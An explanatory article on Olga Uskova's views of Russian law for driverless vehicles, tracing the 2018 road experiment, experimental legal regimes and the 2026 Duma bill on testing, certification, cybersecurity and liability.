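# Olga Uskova on Russian regulation and liability for autonomous vehicles

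## Olga Uskova, her company and the vehicles the law covers

Olga Uskova is a Russian software entrepreneur. In 1993 she and Vladimir Arlazarov founded Cognitive Technologies, a Moscow company whose first products were programs that turned scanned pages into text. The company later moved into driverless vehicles, and in February 2015 it began work with the truck maker Kamaz on a self-driving truck. In interviews from about 2017 on, Uskova said that Russian law was not ready for such vehicles. By her account, it had no rules for mixed traffic, in which driverless cars share the road with ordinary ones, and gave developers no test sites and no way to certify their systems. She also said that insurance would have to change.

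The Russian state has since regulated driverless vehicles in several steps, beginning with a road experiment in 2018. The latest is a bill that the government sent to the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, on 13 November 2026. According to *Правительство внесло в Госдуму законопроект о беспилотном транспорте* (2026), a report by the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, the bill sets permanent rules for admitting driverless cars to the roads and insuring them, and determines who is responsible for accidents. Uskova had raised most of these issues years earlier.

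Uskova's view of the law is of interest because she dealt with it as a developer. She also lobbied. In *Olga Uskova*, an interview with the Tatarstan newspaper Realnoe Vremya, she described her company's efforts to get the Duma to set up a commission on road rules. Her company also sold driving systems for farm machines and trains, so she could compare public roads with settings where the law was less of an obstacle.

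### The company and its products

In November 2019 Cognitive Technologies and Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, announced a binding agreement to create Cognitive Pilot, a separate company for driverless systems. Sberbank took 30% of the shares, and the founders and management of Cognitive Technologies held the other 70%, according to *Market for unmanned cars will form at least another 10 years*, an interview with Uskova by the state news agency TASS. Uskova became chief executive of Cognitive Pilot.

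Uskova listed the company's products in *Cognitive boss on AV safety*, an interview on Cognitive Pilot's website. Its road systems were for city cars, trucks and mining dump trucks, its farm systems were for combine harvesters, sprayers and tractors, and its rail systems were for locomotives and city trams. The road systems relied on video cameras and radar. Most competitors also used lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and Uskova offered a $130 radar as the alternative. One early customer was Hyundai Mobis, a South Korean parts maker, for which her engineers wrote software that recognises cars, cyclists and pedestrians.

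The farm version was simpler. Крутова (2022), in *Внедрение технологий ИИ и машинного обучения для создания системы точного земледелия*, a case study from Moscow's Higher School of Economics, described a harvester system that uses only a video camera and an on-board computer to observe its surroundings. The software sorts the picture into classes such as standing crop and harvested ground. It needs no satellite navigation, and the farmer controls it through a phone or tablet app. In Realnoe Vremya's *The unmanned system is more predictable and safer than the equipment*, Uskova put the price of a related device for tractors at $3,000 and said that a farm could move it from one machine to another.

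By 2020 farming was the larger business. Uskova told RIA Tomsk (2020), a Siberian news agency, that hundreds of combines had worked that year's harvest with the system and that a new $5 million factory in Tomsk was assembling more units. She put the biggest order, for the agricultural group Rusagro, at 800 combines in the interview on the company's site but at 240 in the one with RIA Tomsk. The two numbers may refer to different stages of one contract, but neither interview explains the difference, so they are best treated as a rough indication of scale.

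Autonomous vehicles came to fields and railways first partly because the technical problem is easier there, since a harvester moves slowly and meets few other vehicles. The legal reason is control of the ground. On a public road a driverless car meets strangers, and the rules that coordinate them all give duties to a driver, so the state has to rewrite those rules for everybody to remove the driver. A farm controls its own land and can keep people away from a working machine, and a railway already decides what may run on its tracks and how. In the interview on the company's site, Uskova said that combines were at work in five regions and the conversion of Russian Railways locomotives had begun, while on motor roads there were only a few experiments.

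The advantage has limits. Uskova mentioned the risk of running over someone asleep in the rye or children playing in a field, and a harvester that injures a person raises the same question of compensation as a car does. In 2020 the harvesters steered themselves, but an operator in the cab still watched the cutting height and threshing speed, and RIA Tomsk reported that the company had only just begun to test a fully autonomous mode. Trams fall between harvesters and cars, because they run on rails but in streets full of cars and pedestrians. The tram that her company was developing in Moscow carried 10 to 20 cameras and up to 10 radar sensors.

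After retreating from cars in 2021, the company kept working on these machines. It began mass production of autonomous tractors in 2025. CNews' *ИИ-системы «Когнитив Пилот» повышают безопасность рельсового транспорта* (2026), a company news item, reported in July 2026 that the company's track-detection system was in industrial use on trams. In September, CNews' *«Когнитив Пилот» представила голосового ИИ-ассистента для робо-трактора* (2026) announced a voice assistant for the company's robot tractor.

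### Her commercial interest

Uskova stood to gain from much of what she asked for. In the TASS interview she called for preferential treatment for Russian developers of artificial "brains", free test sites, and state subsidies for protecting driving systems with cryptography. At the time, her company rented test sites in several countries, so free ones in Russia would have cut its costs. She also said in the interview that Cognitive Pilot might be worth $4 billion by 2023, and did not rule out selling shares to the public. Access to the roads mattered to that prospect because the company was also working on a fleet of self-driving taxis for a large city.

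This interest is a reason to treat her claims with care, but it does not refute them. Whether Russia had a procedure for certifying driving systems in 2020 is a question of fact that does not depend on her interest. Some of her requests would also have made work harder for developers, since certification takes time and money, although it can also keep out weaker competitors. Her interest matters more for claims that an outsider cannot easily check, such as that free test sites would be a good use of public money, or that the company's system drives better than a human in any weather. The interview on the company's site includes no comparative test to support the second claim.

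### Levels of automation and two terms of Russian law

Engineers commonly describe driving systems on the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) scale from 0 to 5. At level 0, a human does all the driving. The 2026 bill covers only levels 3 to 5, according to *Беспилотники хотят отправить на дороги* (2026), a regional news report from Южный федеральный.

At level 3 the car drives itself for a time, but a driver must take over when the system signals. For example, the car can drive through a motorway traffic jam while the person at the wheel reads, then hand back control when the road clears.

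A level 4 vehicle needs no driver as long as it stays within set conditions, such as a mapped part of a city. Robotaxis are the everyday example. McKinsey's *Making autonomous-vehicle technology good business* (2025) listed Austin, Las Vegas, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco as American cities where they were available, and said the industry was already charging customers for driverless rides.

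A level 5 car would drive itself without those conditions. It could take a sleeping passenger from central Moscow to a village at the end of an unmarked track in a snowstorm. No such car existed when Asia Times profiled Uskova around April 2020.

Companies and journalists do not always use the level numbers strictly. Uskova said that her company's main system matched level 4. Asia Times repeated the number but added that a driver had to step in when something unforeseen happened, which is closer to level 3. The difference matters legally because a level 3 car always has someone on board whose duty is to respond, and after a crash a court can ask whether that person did so. If a level 4 car was empty, the court has to look elsewhere for who is responsible.

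Russian law calls a vehicle with an automated driving system a "highly automated vehicle" (VATS in the Russian abbreviation), but the exact definition has changed from one measure to the next. Deineko's law journal article *Prospects of Legal Regulating Use of Driverless Transportation Vehicles* (2021) used the term as another name for driverless vehicles. The 2026 bill contains its own definition and a procedure for operating such vehicles without a driver's direct participation, according to BFM.ru's *В Госдуму внесен законопроект о правилах эксплуатации беспилотных автомобилей* (2026). Because the bill starts at level 3, "highly automated" can no longer safely be treated as a synonym for "driverless".

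The other term is "experimental legal regime". A federal law of 31 July 2020 allows the government to set special rules, for a limited time, under which named participants may depart from ordinary law to test a technology. A regime can begin with a proposal from the businesses that want the exemption. According to a letter from Минэкономразвития России, the Ministry of Economic Development, Sber Automotive Technologies and a group of partners sent the ministry a proposal to carry passengers, baggage and goods in highly automated vehicles in certain regions. The ministry then passed the proposal on with a draft government decree. A developer outside the named group stays under ordinary law, whereas permanent rules like those in the 2026 bill would apply to everyone.

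### Permission to test, certification and liability

Discussions of driverless cars often confuse three separate legal matters. One is permission to test, which lets a developer put a vehicle on the road, usually under conditions, while its safety is still in question. Yandex, the Russian internet company, planned to put 200 robotic cars on the roads in 2026, and www1.ru's *Russian Robotaxis to Appear in 2028* (2026) noted that the law still required a test driver in each. Yandex hoped to move that person to the passenger seat, with a red stop button, in 10 to 20 of the cars. The test driver is there because the terms of the permission require one, which is little indication of the level of automation for which Yandex designed the car.

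Certification is a formal finding that a vehicle or driving system meets set safety requirements. In the United States, it is separate from permission to test. *Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a question-and-answer page from Wisconsin's transport department (WisDOT), explains that a federal agency sets vehicle safety standards and manages a process in which manufacturers certify their own products. Most states that allow self-driving cars separately require a permit before testing. The department says it is undetermined who licenses the automation itself. Businesses also use the word "certification" more loosely. When Uskova told RIA Tomsk that her company had a five-level certification system for its own products, she was describing internal quality control, which has no legal force on the road.

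Liability rules determine who pays or faces punishment after someone is harmed. In March 2018 a Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a pedestrian, the first death of its kind according to IQ.HSE's *On Autopilot*. Uber was free to test on that road, but that did not settle who should answer for the death. Certification would not have settled it either, because a vehicle can meet every requirement and still injure someone. A legislature can therefore resolve testing, certification or liability and leave the other two open, and a general demand for "legislation" may refer to any of them.

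### The record of her statements

Uskova still speaks often in public, though about other subjects. In www1.ru's *Как в фильме «Интерстеллар»* (2025), she described tractors that communicate with one another and work in a swarm. On 2 October 2026, the news site Vesti.ru published two of her comments on the AI business. In *Глава Cognitive Technologies* (Теляшев, 2026), she said that Russia lags badly in the large-scale use of AI, and in *В Cognitive Technologies заявили, что не всем игрокам рынка ИИ хватит места* (Тюлюбаева, 2026), she predicted that many AI firms would fail. *Эксперт* (Попов, 2026) quoted her on AI-generated content on 30 November, seventeen days after the driverless vehicle bill reached the Duma.

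| Date | Source | Language | Discusses road law |
|---|---|---|---|
| About May 2017 | Realnoe Vremya | English translation | Yes |
| Undated | Realnoe Vremya, on farm machinery | English translation | No |
| About 2019–20 | Cognitive Pilot | English | Yes |
| 15 April 2020 | TASS | English version | Yes |
| About April 2020 | Asia Times | English | Yes |
| 1 September 2020 | RIA Tomsk | English version | No |
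| October 2025 | www1.ru | English version | No |
| 2 October 2026 | Теляшев; Тюлюбаева | Russian | No |
| 30 November 2026 | Попов | Russian | No |

Several of these dates are inferences. The first Realnoe Vremya interview ends with a question about WannaCry, a computer virus that spread in May 2017. The TASS report gives only a day and month, but its references to the Sberbank deal and to plans for 2023 point to 2020. Asia Times mentions an American proposal on driverless cars from the month before, which fits April 2020.

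Searches found no Russian originals of the TASS interview or the two in Realnoe Vremya. The translations are sometimes rough. For example, TASS has "training ranges" where Realnoe Vremya has "polygons", from the Russian word for a test site. Uskova's general meaning is clear enough, but the translations can't safely support an argument that depends on her exact choice of a legal term.

Searches also found no statement by Uskova from 2021 to 2026 on road law. Her known views on the subject therefore predate the use of the experimental regimes, and her opinion of the 2026 bill is unknown.

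## Permission to drive on public roads

When Uskova spoke to Realnoe Vremya around May 2017, Russia had no rules for allowing driverless vehicles on its roads, even for tests. She argued that developers could not release such cars onto the streets until somebody set rules for "mixed flows" of human and driverless traffic. She said America and Germany had already passed laws, while Russia had not even set up a body to do the work. She also thought Russia had about three years left to win a strong position in robotics.

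### The argument of 2017

A developer's need for new rules depended on whether the car still had a driver. Russia is a party to the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. An amendment that took effect in March 2016 allowed automated driving systems, but according to the legal scholar A. V. Neznamov, whom Deineko quotes, the driver must be able to switch the system off at any moment. A test car with an engineer at the wheel could meet that condition, but an empty car could not, at least on a strict reading. Deineko reads the treaty more loosely and thinks the driver may sit in a control centre, in which case Russia could allow empty cars by changing only its own law.

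Deineko also gives an example of a problem in mixed traffic. A driverless car on a narrow road comes up behind an accident, and the road markings forbid crossing into the oncoming lane. Most human drivers would look ahead and go round. A car that obeys the markings holds up everyone behind it unless the rules let a remote operator check the cameras and permit the manoeuvre.

Some testing went ahead despite the lack of rules. In February 2018, Yandex drove a converted Toyota Prius around Moscow without the government's prior approval, according to The Bell's *New legislation set to regulate Russia’s burgeoning driverless car market*. A company as large as Yandex could take that risk more easily than a small developer.

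Uskova's comparison with the United States and Germany was roughly right, but the two countries had allowed different things. The United States had no federal statute on driverless cars in 2017. Some states had their own laws, which differed. Michigan did not require an engineer in the driver's seat, while California still did. The United States was also freer to experiment because it is not a party to the Vienna Convention.

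Germany was the closer model for Russia because the same treaty bound both countries. Its parliament amended the Road Traffic Act in spring 2017. The amendment, in force from June, let a driver hand control to an automated system and turn away from the road, but the driver had to stay ready to take over. Germany did not legislate for cars without a driver on board until 2021, so a Russian law modelled on the 2017 amendment would not have permitted driverless taxis.

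The evidence largely supports what she said about Russia. A 2016 study by Deineko found that the law did not define a driverless vehicle, gave no way to register one or admit it to the roads, and left liability unsettled. Иванова (2026), in *Определение круга субъектов ответственности за вред, причиненный высокоавтоматизированным транспортным средством*, dates the first government acts on the subject to 2018, beginning with a plan approved that March to remove legal barriers to Avtonet, the driverless transport branch of a state technology programme. That programme was already running in 2017, so officials were working on driverless transport but had not yet produced any road rules. Uskova herself said that a 2015 government decision on the test infrastructure Kamaz would need had disappeared into "an endless examination".

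Her three-year deadline is harder to defend. She said that a country has five to seven years to establish itself in a new field like robotics, and that four of them had passed. She did not explain where those numbers came from or what would count as a strong position. She also did not hold to the deadline. Around 2020, when the chance should have passed by her count, she told the interviewer on Cognitive Pilot's site that she hoped Russia would soon catch up with the United States and China in legislation and investment. Russia did fall behind. American companies were charging for driverless rides by 2025, while Yandex's cars still carried test drivers in 2026. The delay in passing a law may have contributed, but so may the American companies' much larger budgets.

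### Her remarks of 2019–20

In the same interview, Uskova blamed the law for the small number of experiments on Russian motor roads: "the legislation is not yet ready for these kind of tests". Searches found neither the interview's exact date nor its original publication. However, it looks back on 2019, and by then road tests had been legal in two regions for about a year under a government decree. If she meant that developers had no legal way to test on a road, she was wrong. She may have meant tests without a driver, which the decree did not allow, or tests outside the two regions.

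Uskova said that most countries, not only Russia, lacked developed legislation and certification for robotic cars, and that this would leave projects at level 4 with commercial risks for the next 15 years.

In April 2020 she told TASS that the market for driverless vehicles, in Russia and elsewhere, would take at least ten years to form. Traffic rules and insurance would have to change, and progress on both was slow in every country she looked at. It was also unclear whether people would keep owning cars or switch to taxis and car sharing, which affects what a developer should build. She expected no radical change in the next few years and said the first thing to think about was a regulatory framework.

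Uskova's forecast has held up so far in Russia. The bill now before the Duma would introduce permanent rules in September 2027, more than seven years after she spoke, and developers could hardly build a mass market before then. The forecast looks too cautious for American cities with paid robotaxis, unless a formed market means something larger than taxi services in a handful of places.

Uskova also asked for physical and virtual test sites. A physical site is closed ground where developers can test a car with dummies, junctions and bad surfaces without endangering anyone. A virtual site is a simulation that can test a driving system on the same rare event, such as a child running out between parked cars, thousands of times with small changes. Uskova said that start-ups could not afford to buy such simulations, and she wanted the authorities to develop them.

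These requests suggest that Uskova wanted developers to train their systems on closed or simulated ground while the state wrote the rules, and to put cars into ordinary traffic only after the rules were in place. She never said whether those rules had to be a permanent statute. Temporary permission for named companies might have satisfied her in 2017, when she complained that developers could not get onto the streets at all.

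### Experiment before legislation

The state dealt with public roads first. In November 2018 the government issued decree 1415, which opened parts of Moscow and Tatarstan to automated cars from 1 December 2018 to 1 March 2022. The decree applied to vehicles already approved for Russian roads that a developer had fitted with an automated driving system. The owner could not sell or transfer such a vehicle during the experiment, and a driver had to sit in the driver's seat at all times. Deineko thought the driver requirement suited level 3 automation, although the rest of the decree seemed to him to describe levels 4 and 5. He suggested moving the engineer to another seat as an interim step.

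Smaller companies worried that they would be shut out of the experiment, because the draft set a minimum for a developer's equity capital and required insurance of almost $200,000 for each vehicle. The Bell reported the capital requirement as $1.7 billion, probably a slip for $1.7 million, since the same article described the bus maker Volgabus as reaching the threshold by increasing its capital tenfold. The experiment did not stay limited to giants like Yandex. Late in 2020 StarLine, a company best known for car alarms, announced that its vehicle had passed the official checks required before road testing.

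When Dmitry Medvedev, then prime minister, signed the decree, he said that the government needed the experiment to finalise changes in traffic rules for these vehicles and to test the regulations themselves (TASS, 2018). He and Uskova both wanted new traffic rules, but he wanted experience on real roads before writing them. Yandex welcomed the decree and said it had repeatedly asked for one.

There is a good case for Medvedev's order. In 2018 Russian legislators could not know how often an engineer would have to take the wheel on an icy Moscow street, or how other drivers would behave around a car that never breaks the speed limit. Deineko called experimenting first more prudent than legislating "by intuition". But Neznamov doubted that Moscow and Tatarstan could supply enough data for the whole country, since their roads were better than elsewhere and the two regions had similar climates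 and terrain. In March 2020 the government added eleven more regions, from Krasnodar in the south to Yamalo-Nenets in the Arctic, which partly met the objection.

Deineko also raised a problem of fairness. If automated cars make accidents more likely, people in the chosen regions carry a risk that other Russians do not, and nobody asked for their consent. He suggested, as a possible answer, that a machine obeys the rules and concentrates better than the average driver. By 2021 he knew of only one accident that an automated car had been responsible for, in Moscow in 2019, and he attributed it to an error by the engineer on board. One accident is poor evidence of the accident rate without the distance driven. There was also a human in the driver's seat, so the case is of little use in judging how safe an empty car would be.

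The state's experiments have an end date, so a company may spend years on a product without knowing whether the law will ever let it sell it. A permanent statute removes much of that doubt. Uskova's order, with the statute first, therefore serves developers better on this point, but it means writing the rules with less evidence. Russia could have compromised as Germany did, by legislating early for cars with a driver on board and leaving empty cars for later.

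Parliament gave the experiment a statutory basis only afterwards, in the law of 31 July 2020 on experimental legal regimes. Each regime needs a government decree and an opinion from a designated business organisation, Цифровая экономика ("Digital Economy"). The organisation considered Yandex's programme, the first to win approval, in September 2021, and the government approved it in March 2022, about twenty months after the law.

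### The retreat from cars

Uskova's company, Cognitive Pilot, had already announced in early February 2021 that it was freezing its work on control systems for autonomous road vehicles, according to ICT.Moscow's *Sberbank bought Yo-Engineering, the developer of hybrid car Yo-mobile* (2021). It continued its work on farm machines and rail transport, and added infrastructure for "smart cities".

Иванова writes that the company changed its priorities partly because neither research nor regulation gave developers confidence that they could put a finished product into use. She cites a 9 February 2021 report in the business daily Vedomosti, with a headline about Sberbank's joint venture freezing its driverless car project. Searches did not find that report, so it is uncertain whether the explanation came from Uskova, the newspaper or Иванова's own reading of events.

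The explanation fits what Uskova had been saying. A company that expects 15 years of commercial risk on the road, and already has paying customers on farms, has an obvious reason to concentrate on farms. But several facts suggest that Russian law was not the main cause:

- Uskova had named Korea, China, Germany and the United States as the markets that interested her for car systems. Russia was not on the list, so Russian road law could not by itself have ruined the plan.
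- Russian law was becoming more permissive. The government had widened the experiment and, according to the business newsletter Russia Briefing, had approved a plan for road tests without an engineer in the driving seat, to begin in 2021.
- Yandex, Kamaz and Sberbank's own driverless unit, SberAutoTech, carried on under the same rules.

Money may have mattered more. On 5 February 2021 RUSSOFT's *Developer of AI for autonomous driving seeks investors* (2021) reported that Uskova was in talks with investors and was considering a private sale of shares that year. Sberbank, a shareholder in Cognitive Pilot, was meanwhile building up SberAutoTech. Later that month it bought the engineering company behind the Yo-mobile, an abandoned Russian hybrid car, and assigned the team to SberAutoTech's driverless projects. Cognitive Pilot faced a long wait for revenue from cars while its shareholder was becoming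 a competitor. Legal uncertainty made the wait longer and the outcome less predictable, which would have been a bigger problem for a company seeking capital than for Sberbank or Yandex. That uncertainty was probably one reason for the retreat, but the evidence does not show that it was the decisive one.

The need for permission still influenced where the company expanded. In August 2021 Uskova said that American sales of its farm systems would begin in Kansas, Ohio, Oklahoma and Texas, which required no licence for them, and in Delaware, where the company already had one. RUSSOFT's *Russian Cognitive Pilot aims to sell agricultural drones in challenging American markets* (2021) described the products as flying machines, probably because of a mistranslation. The Russian word for a drone also covers driverless ground machines like the ones the company makes. The company planned to sell about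 2,000 units by the end of 2022, including 700 in the United States and Canada.

### From test drivers to remote operators

The regime that the government approved for Yandex in March 2022, under decree 309, went further than the 2018 experiment. It divided highly automated vehicles into two categories. Vehicles in the first have a test driver on board. Those in the second have no test driver, and an operator sets their route and directs them remotely.

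The decree also limited each category to particular places. According to *Правительство утвердило программу ЭПР по эксплуатации беспилотного транспорта* (Цифровая экономика, 2022), cars with a test driver could use the streets of Moscow, the technology town of Innopolis in Tatarstan and the federal territory of Sirius on the Black Sea. Cars without one could run only in Innopolis and at Skolkovo, an innovation centre in Moscow. The test driver could now sit in the front passenger seat, much as Deineko had proposed. Yandex chose Yasenevo, a residential district in south-west Moscow, for its first robotaxis and said a ride would cost the same as an ordinary taxi.

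Freight followed in the summer of 2023, when six Kamaz trucks and three from SberAutoTech began regular commercial runs on the M-11, the motorway between Moscow and St Petersburg. A motorway is an easier place to start than a city because it has no crossroads and few pedestrians. The choice of companies must have struck Uskova, since her own firm had started work on a self-driving truck with Kamaz eight years earlier and Sberbank had been her partner.

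The state was slower to turn these trials into general law. Russia Briefing described a plan to create the legal conditions for driverless vehicles between 2021 and 2024. In March 2022 Dmitry Ter-Stepanov, a deputy head of Цифровая экономика, expected live testing to help change the general rules in three years. According to *Законопроект об автономных транспортных средствах подготовили для Госдумы* (Коммерсантъ, 2026), the transport ministry began working on a bill in 2021. It published a first draft that year, another in 2022 and the last one for public discussion early in 2026. The government approved the final text on 12 November 2026 and sent it to the Duma the next day.

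Bill 34168-9 would replace the separate regimes with one set of rules for automation levels 3 to 5 on roads and tram tracks. Its definition of a highly automated vehicle refers to the level of automation and to government safety requirements, according to Парламентская газета's *В Госдуму внесли законопроект о правилах эксплуатации беспилотных авто на дорогах* (Крюков, 2026). Unlike the 2018 decree, the definition mentions neither converting an existing car nor a ban on selling it. Manufacturers could design a highly automated vehicle from the start and sell it as an ordinary product. Operators could use one for freight, as a taxi or on a regular passenger route, according to Коммерсантъ's *Правительство внесло в Госдуму проект о регулировании движения беспилотных авто* (2026). Once the experimental regimes end, such vehicles could use every road in the country if they met the bill's requirements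 for registration, equipment and insurance.

Level 4 and 5 vehicles could travel with nobody at the wheel, but only while connected to a remote support service. According to РАПСИ, the service's operators monitor the vehicle and can take control. They must complete training under transport ministry programmes, report accidents to the traffic police and call the emergency services if anyone is hurt. They must also stop or restrict a vehicle when the interior ministry, the FSB security service or certain other agencies demand it.

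The bill would therefore end the test driver's job without removing human supervision. A robotaxi company would need staff and a dependable connection wherever its cars drive themselves, which could limit where the business is profitable. For example, a level 5 car might be legally allowed in a village but unable to operate there because of poor mobile coverage.

It is less clear how far the bill provides the rules for mixed traffic that Uskova asked for in 2017. It determines which vehicles may enter traffic and who must supervise them. For other road users, the main change in the press summaries is a special marking, probably a sign, to identify highly automated vehicles. The government would choose the design later. The summaries do not mention a rule for cases like Deineko's car behind the accident. The bill may leave such details to the traffic rules, which the government sets by decree.

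The planned starting date is 1 September 2027. *В Госдуму внесен законопроект о регулировании работы беспилотного транспорта* (Агентство «Москва», 2026) links this date to a special procedure for provisions that impose compulsory requirements on businesses. The transport ministry has until the same day to prepare separate amendments on administrative and criminal penalties. The government forecasts that driverless vehicles might make up half of those on Russian roads by 2050.

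The Duma has not yet passed the bill. On 27 November 2026 Ведомости reported, in *Бизнес просит ускорить рассмотрение в ГД законопроекта об автономном транспорте*, that businesses were asking deputies to consider it sooner. Searches found no report of a first reading by 5 December. The bill needs three readings in the Duma, the approval of the upper house and the president's signature before it can take effect.

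## Certification and security of driving systems

The 2026 bill would allow highly automated vehicles on the roads only if they meet safety requirements, so someone has to verify that they do. Laboratories already do this for brakes by loading the car, bringing it to a set speed and measuring the stopping distance. Other brakes built to the same design should perform the same way, and if one fails, an engineer can take it apart and find the faulty part.

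An inspector cannot take a driving system apart like this, because its ability to recognise pedestrians usually comes from a neural network, a program that has learned from a very large number of pictures. What it has learned is spread over millions of numerical settings, none of which recognises pedestrians on its own. An inspector can show the network ten thousand pedestrians and count the misses, but still won't know how it will respond to someone carrying a ladder in sleet. Иванова points out that errors in recognition or route planning can injure people even when the hardware has no defect.

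Siemens' *Autonomous vehicle safety assurance* names two of the engineering standards that cover parts of the problem, ISO 26262 and SOTIF. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a computer crash or a sensor losing power. SOTIF, short for "safety of the intended functionality", covers a system that works as designed but still does something dangerous, such as braking hard for a shadow.

Road testing alone would take too long to show that a driverless car is as safe as a human driver. Suppose, as a round number, that human drivers cause one fatal accident per 100 million kilometres. If a driverless car were equally dangerous, its chance of covering *n* kilometres without a fatal accident would be e^(−*n*/100,000,000), which falls to 5% at about 300 million kilometres. A developer would therefore need to cover roughly that distance without a fatal accident to show, with 95% confidence,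 that its system is no worse than a human. The 200 cars that Yandex planned for 2026 would need nearly 14 years to do this if each drove 300 kilometres a day. A certifier therefore has to use staged and simulated cases as well, and the test sites that Uskova wanted could also be used for the staged ones.

The software also changes after approval. A developer can send a new version to every car overnight, and a version that handles snow better may handle tram stops worse. Strictly speaking, the count of test kilometres then restarts. Retesting every change delays urgent repairs, but the certifier gives up much of its control if the maker decides which changes need retesting.

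In some situations, people do not even agree on what the car should do. According to EWDN's 2016 article *Unmanned cars could become new instrument for crime, fears Russian police*, Cognitive Technologies asked more than 80,000 people in Russia how a driverless car should act when it cannot save everyone. They preferred the outcome that saved the most lives. Uskova suspected that most had not realised they might be the passenger the car sacrificed.

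### Uskova's case for Russian certification

Uskova first raised certification as a question of national standards. Around May 2017 she complained to Realnoe Vremya that the responsible ministry was not working on Russian standards and that the country would adopt other people's. She said that as a result "in a few years we will be certified by foreigners", and that Russian companies would pay foreign consultants a great deal of money.

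In April 2020 Uskova told TASS that artificial intelligence was "a new type of product" that needed regulation and certification. In the same answer she asked for preferences for Russian developers. Her argument was partly about safety, since tests designed for older products do not fit this one, and partly about industrial policy, including who would write the standards and who would profit from them.

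The safety argument is sound. Deineko considered software defects arguably the greatest risk in highly automated vehicles, and a procedure that checks only brakes and lights would miss them. But Uskova did not name a test, a pass mark or a body to run the tests. Certifying too early also has drawbacks. With a weak test, officials approve a system that nobody has examined properly, and a very detailed test can tie developers to the designs that were current when officials wrote it.

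The government took a first step on 25 March 2020, three weeks before Uskova's interview, when it approved a concept for road safety with driverless vehicles. This was a planning document and did not create a certificate that developers could apply for.

Her industrial argument is weaker. A car does not become safer because Russians wrote its standard. Local conditions matter, since snow can hide lane markings for months, but that is a reason to add winter tests to an international standard rather than to write a separate one. Deineko wanted Russian rules to stay compatible with international documents and in 2021 saw hardly any objective reason to ignore European lawmaking. Compatibility would also have helped Uskova's company, which hoped to sell its car systems abroad and would have had to meet foreign requirements there whatever Russia decided.

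Uskova was more convincing about influence. Companies that help write a standard learn early what it will require, while latecomers pay for advice. Even so, foreigners have not taken over certification in the way she predicted. Russia used its own state tests for the road experiment, and under the bill the Russian government sets the safety requirements. Russia has borrowed concepts instead, since the bill's levels of automation follow the American SAE's scale.

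Linking certification to preferences also creates a conflict of interest, because a state that wants its own developers to win has a reason to be lenient when it tests them. The state could reduce this conflict by having one body pay the subsidy and another assess safety, but Uskova did not discuss how to keep the two roles separate.

### The car as a weapon

Security came up earlier than certification. In the 2016 article, Alexander Bykov, a senior road police officer, complained that nobody had studied the dangers of driverless cars. The road police said that criminals in Russia had already hijacked cars remotely by electronic means. Experts at Cognitive Technologies confirmed that someone could use a driverless car as a weapon, and described three ways to attack one: interfering with the sensors and devices it uses to find its position, damaging it physically so that the artificial intelligence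 loses some functions, or hacking the control system.

Uskova replied that her company's design resisted outside influence best because the camera and the "intelligence" were both in the cab. This is plausible for the first kind of attack, since a car that relies less on outside signals gives an attacker fewer signals to jam or fake. It is less convincing for the others, because a camera in the cab still records whatever somebody puts in front of it, and malicious software can still reach a computer there.

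She also said the company's protection against hackers was similar to that of major financial institutions. The article includes no test of this claim. The comparison is also imperfect, because a lorry at motorway speed can't be frozen during an investigation the way a suspicious payment can. It has to keep driving or find somewhere to stop. Uskova admitted that her engineers had not found a model that could fully protect a driverless car, which was more candid than her usual claims about the product.

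Four years later she said that no one had yet tackled the cryptographic protection of "highly intelligent systems", and told TASS that the state should join in and subsidise it. In the basic technique, a maker adds a digital signature to each software update, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The car checks the signature before installing the update and rejects a forgery. It can use the same check to confirm that an order to stop came from its real operator. The method fails if someone steals the key, and it does not protect against faulty software signed by the maker or road signs altered to mislead the camera.

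Her claim that nobody had begun was too broad. Deineko cites documents that dealt at length with secure software and producers' duty to prevent hacking, including a 2017 European Parliament resolution and a 2020 European Commission paper. Her own company had advertised bank-grade protection in 2016, which presumably involved some cryptography. She may have meant that nobody in the Russian government had taken up the subject, or that nobody had developed a method specifically for learned systems.

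Subsidies make more sense for shared security work that no single start-up would finance, such as a common method of testing for weaknesses, than for securing each company's own cars. The case for public money is reasonable, because the victims of a hijacked car may be people who never bought one, and a developer that weighs only its own losses will spend too little on security. But a legal duty to protect the car, backed by penalties, also makes the developer spend more, and the company that earns money from the car pays for it.

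### Approval for the 2018 experiment

The 2018 experiment largely avoided the problem of certifying a machine-learned driving system, because it admitted only converted cars that already had ordinary approval. But that approval covered the car as built, before the driving system was added. The human in the driver's seat had to compensate for anything the checks on the converted car missed.

Certification may mean little in this setting. Late in 2020, the car alarm company StarLine announced certification through state road tests, but according to Иванова, this would only have allowed it to begin testing on public roads.

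It is also unclear whether the car had passed. Иванова's word, *прохождение*, can mean either completing the tests or undergoing them. *RICAR*, StarLine's web page about the car, still lists certification among the company's plans for the near future, along with trial drives on public roads in various regions. The page is undated, so it may be older than the announcement.

The order of events is also puzzling. According to Up Great's *Winter City team to complete its first self-driving ride* (2020), the car had already driven in traffic near the Field of Mars in central St Petersburg on 10 July 2020, with a test engineer on board. St Petersburg had joined the experiment that March. Neither Up Great nor StarLine explains the legal basis for the drive.

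StarLine's published results also show that a car can perform well without being proven safe. In the final of the Winter City technology contest in December 2019, its car achieved the best result among the participants, covering 50 kilometres in 2 hours 47 minutes, an average of about 18 kilometres an hour. The company was still planning an object detection system for poor visibility and lighting. A certifier would need to know how the car behaves in those conditions before approving it to run without a driver.

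### What the bill requires of the vehicle

The bill combines rules about safety with rules about who may control the technology. Every vehicle would need an event recorder, or "black box", that continuously stores data on how its systems work. Investigators could use the data to reconstruct an accident, and the data would also count when they decide how to divide payment. Uskova's company had planned such recorders in 2016. The vehicle would also need a connection to ERA-GLONASS, the Russian system that automatically alerts emergency services after a crash. These devices are useful after something has gone wrong, including for engineers learning from it, but they do not show in advance that a car drives well.

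One technical rule concerns driving itself. According to SecurityLab's *Таксисты, ваше время вышло* (2026), a system that can no longer continue safely must perform a "minimal risk manoeuvre", a sequence of actions that lowers the chance of an accident and brings the vehicle to a safe stop. At level 3, this applies when the driver ignores the signal to take over. The rule gives certifiers a specific behaviour to test, though the right manoeuvre differs between an empty street and the middle lane of a motorway.

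The bill's cybersecurity rules come closest to what Uskova wanted in 2020. SecurityLab reported that the bill requires manufacturers to protect their software from unauthorised interference and correct security flaws. When they find a dangerous error, they must issue a fix, tell the owners and, if necessary, suspend use of the vehicles. They must also report flaws that affect information security to the national coordination centre for computer incidents. Press reports on the bill mention neither a cryptographic standard nor the subsidy she asked for.

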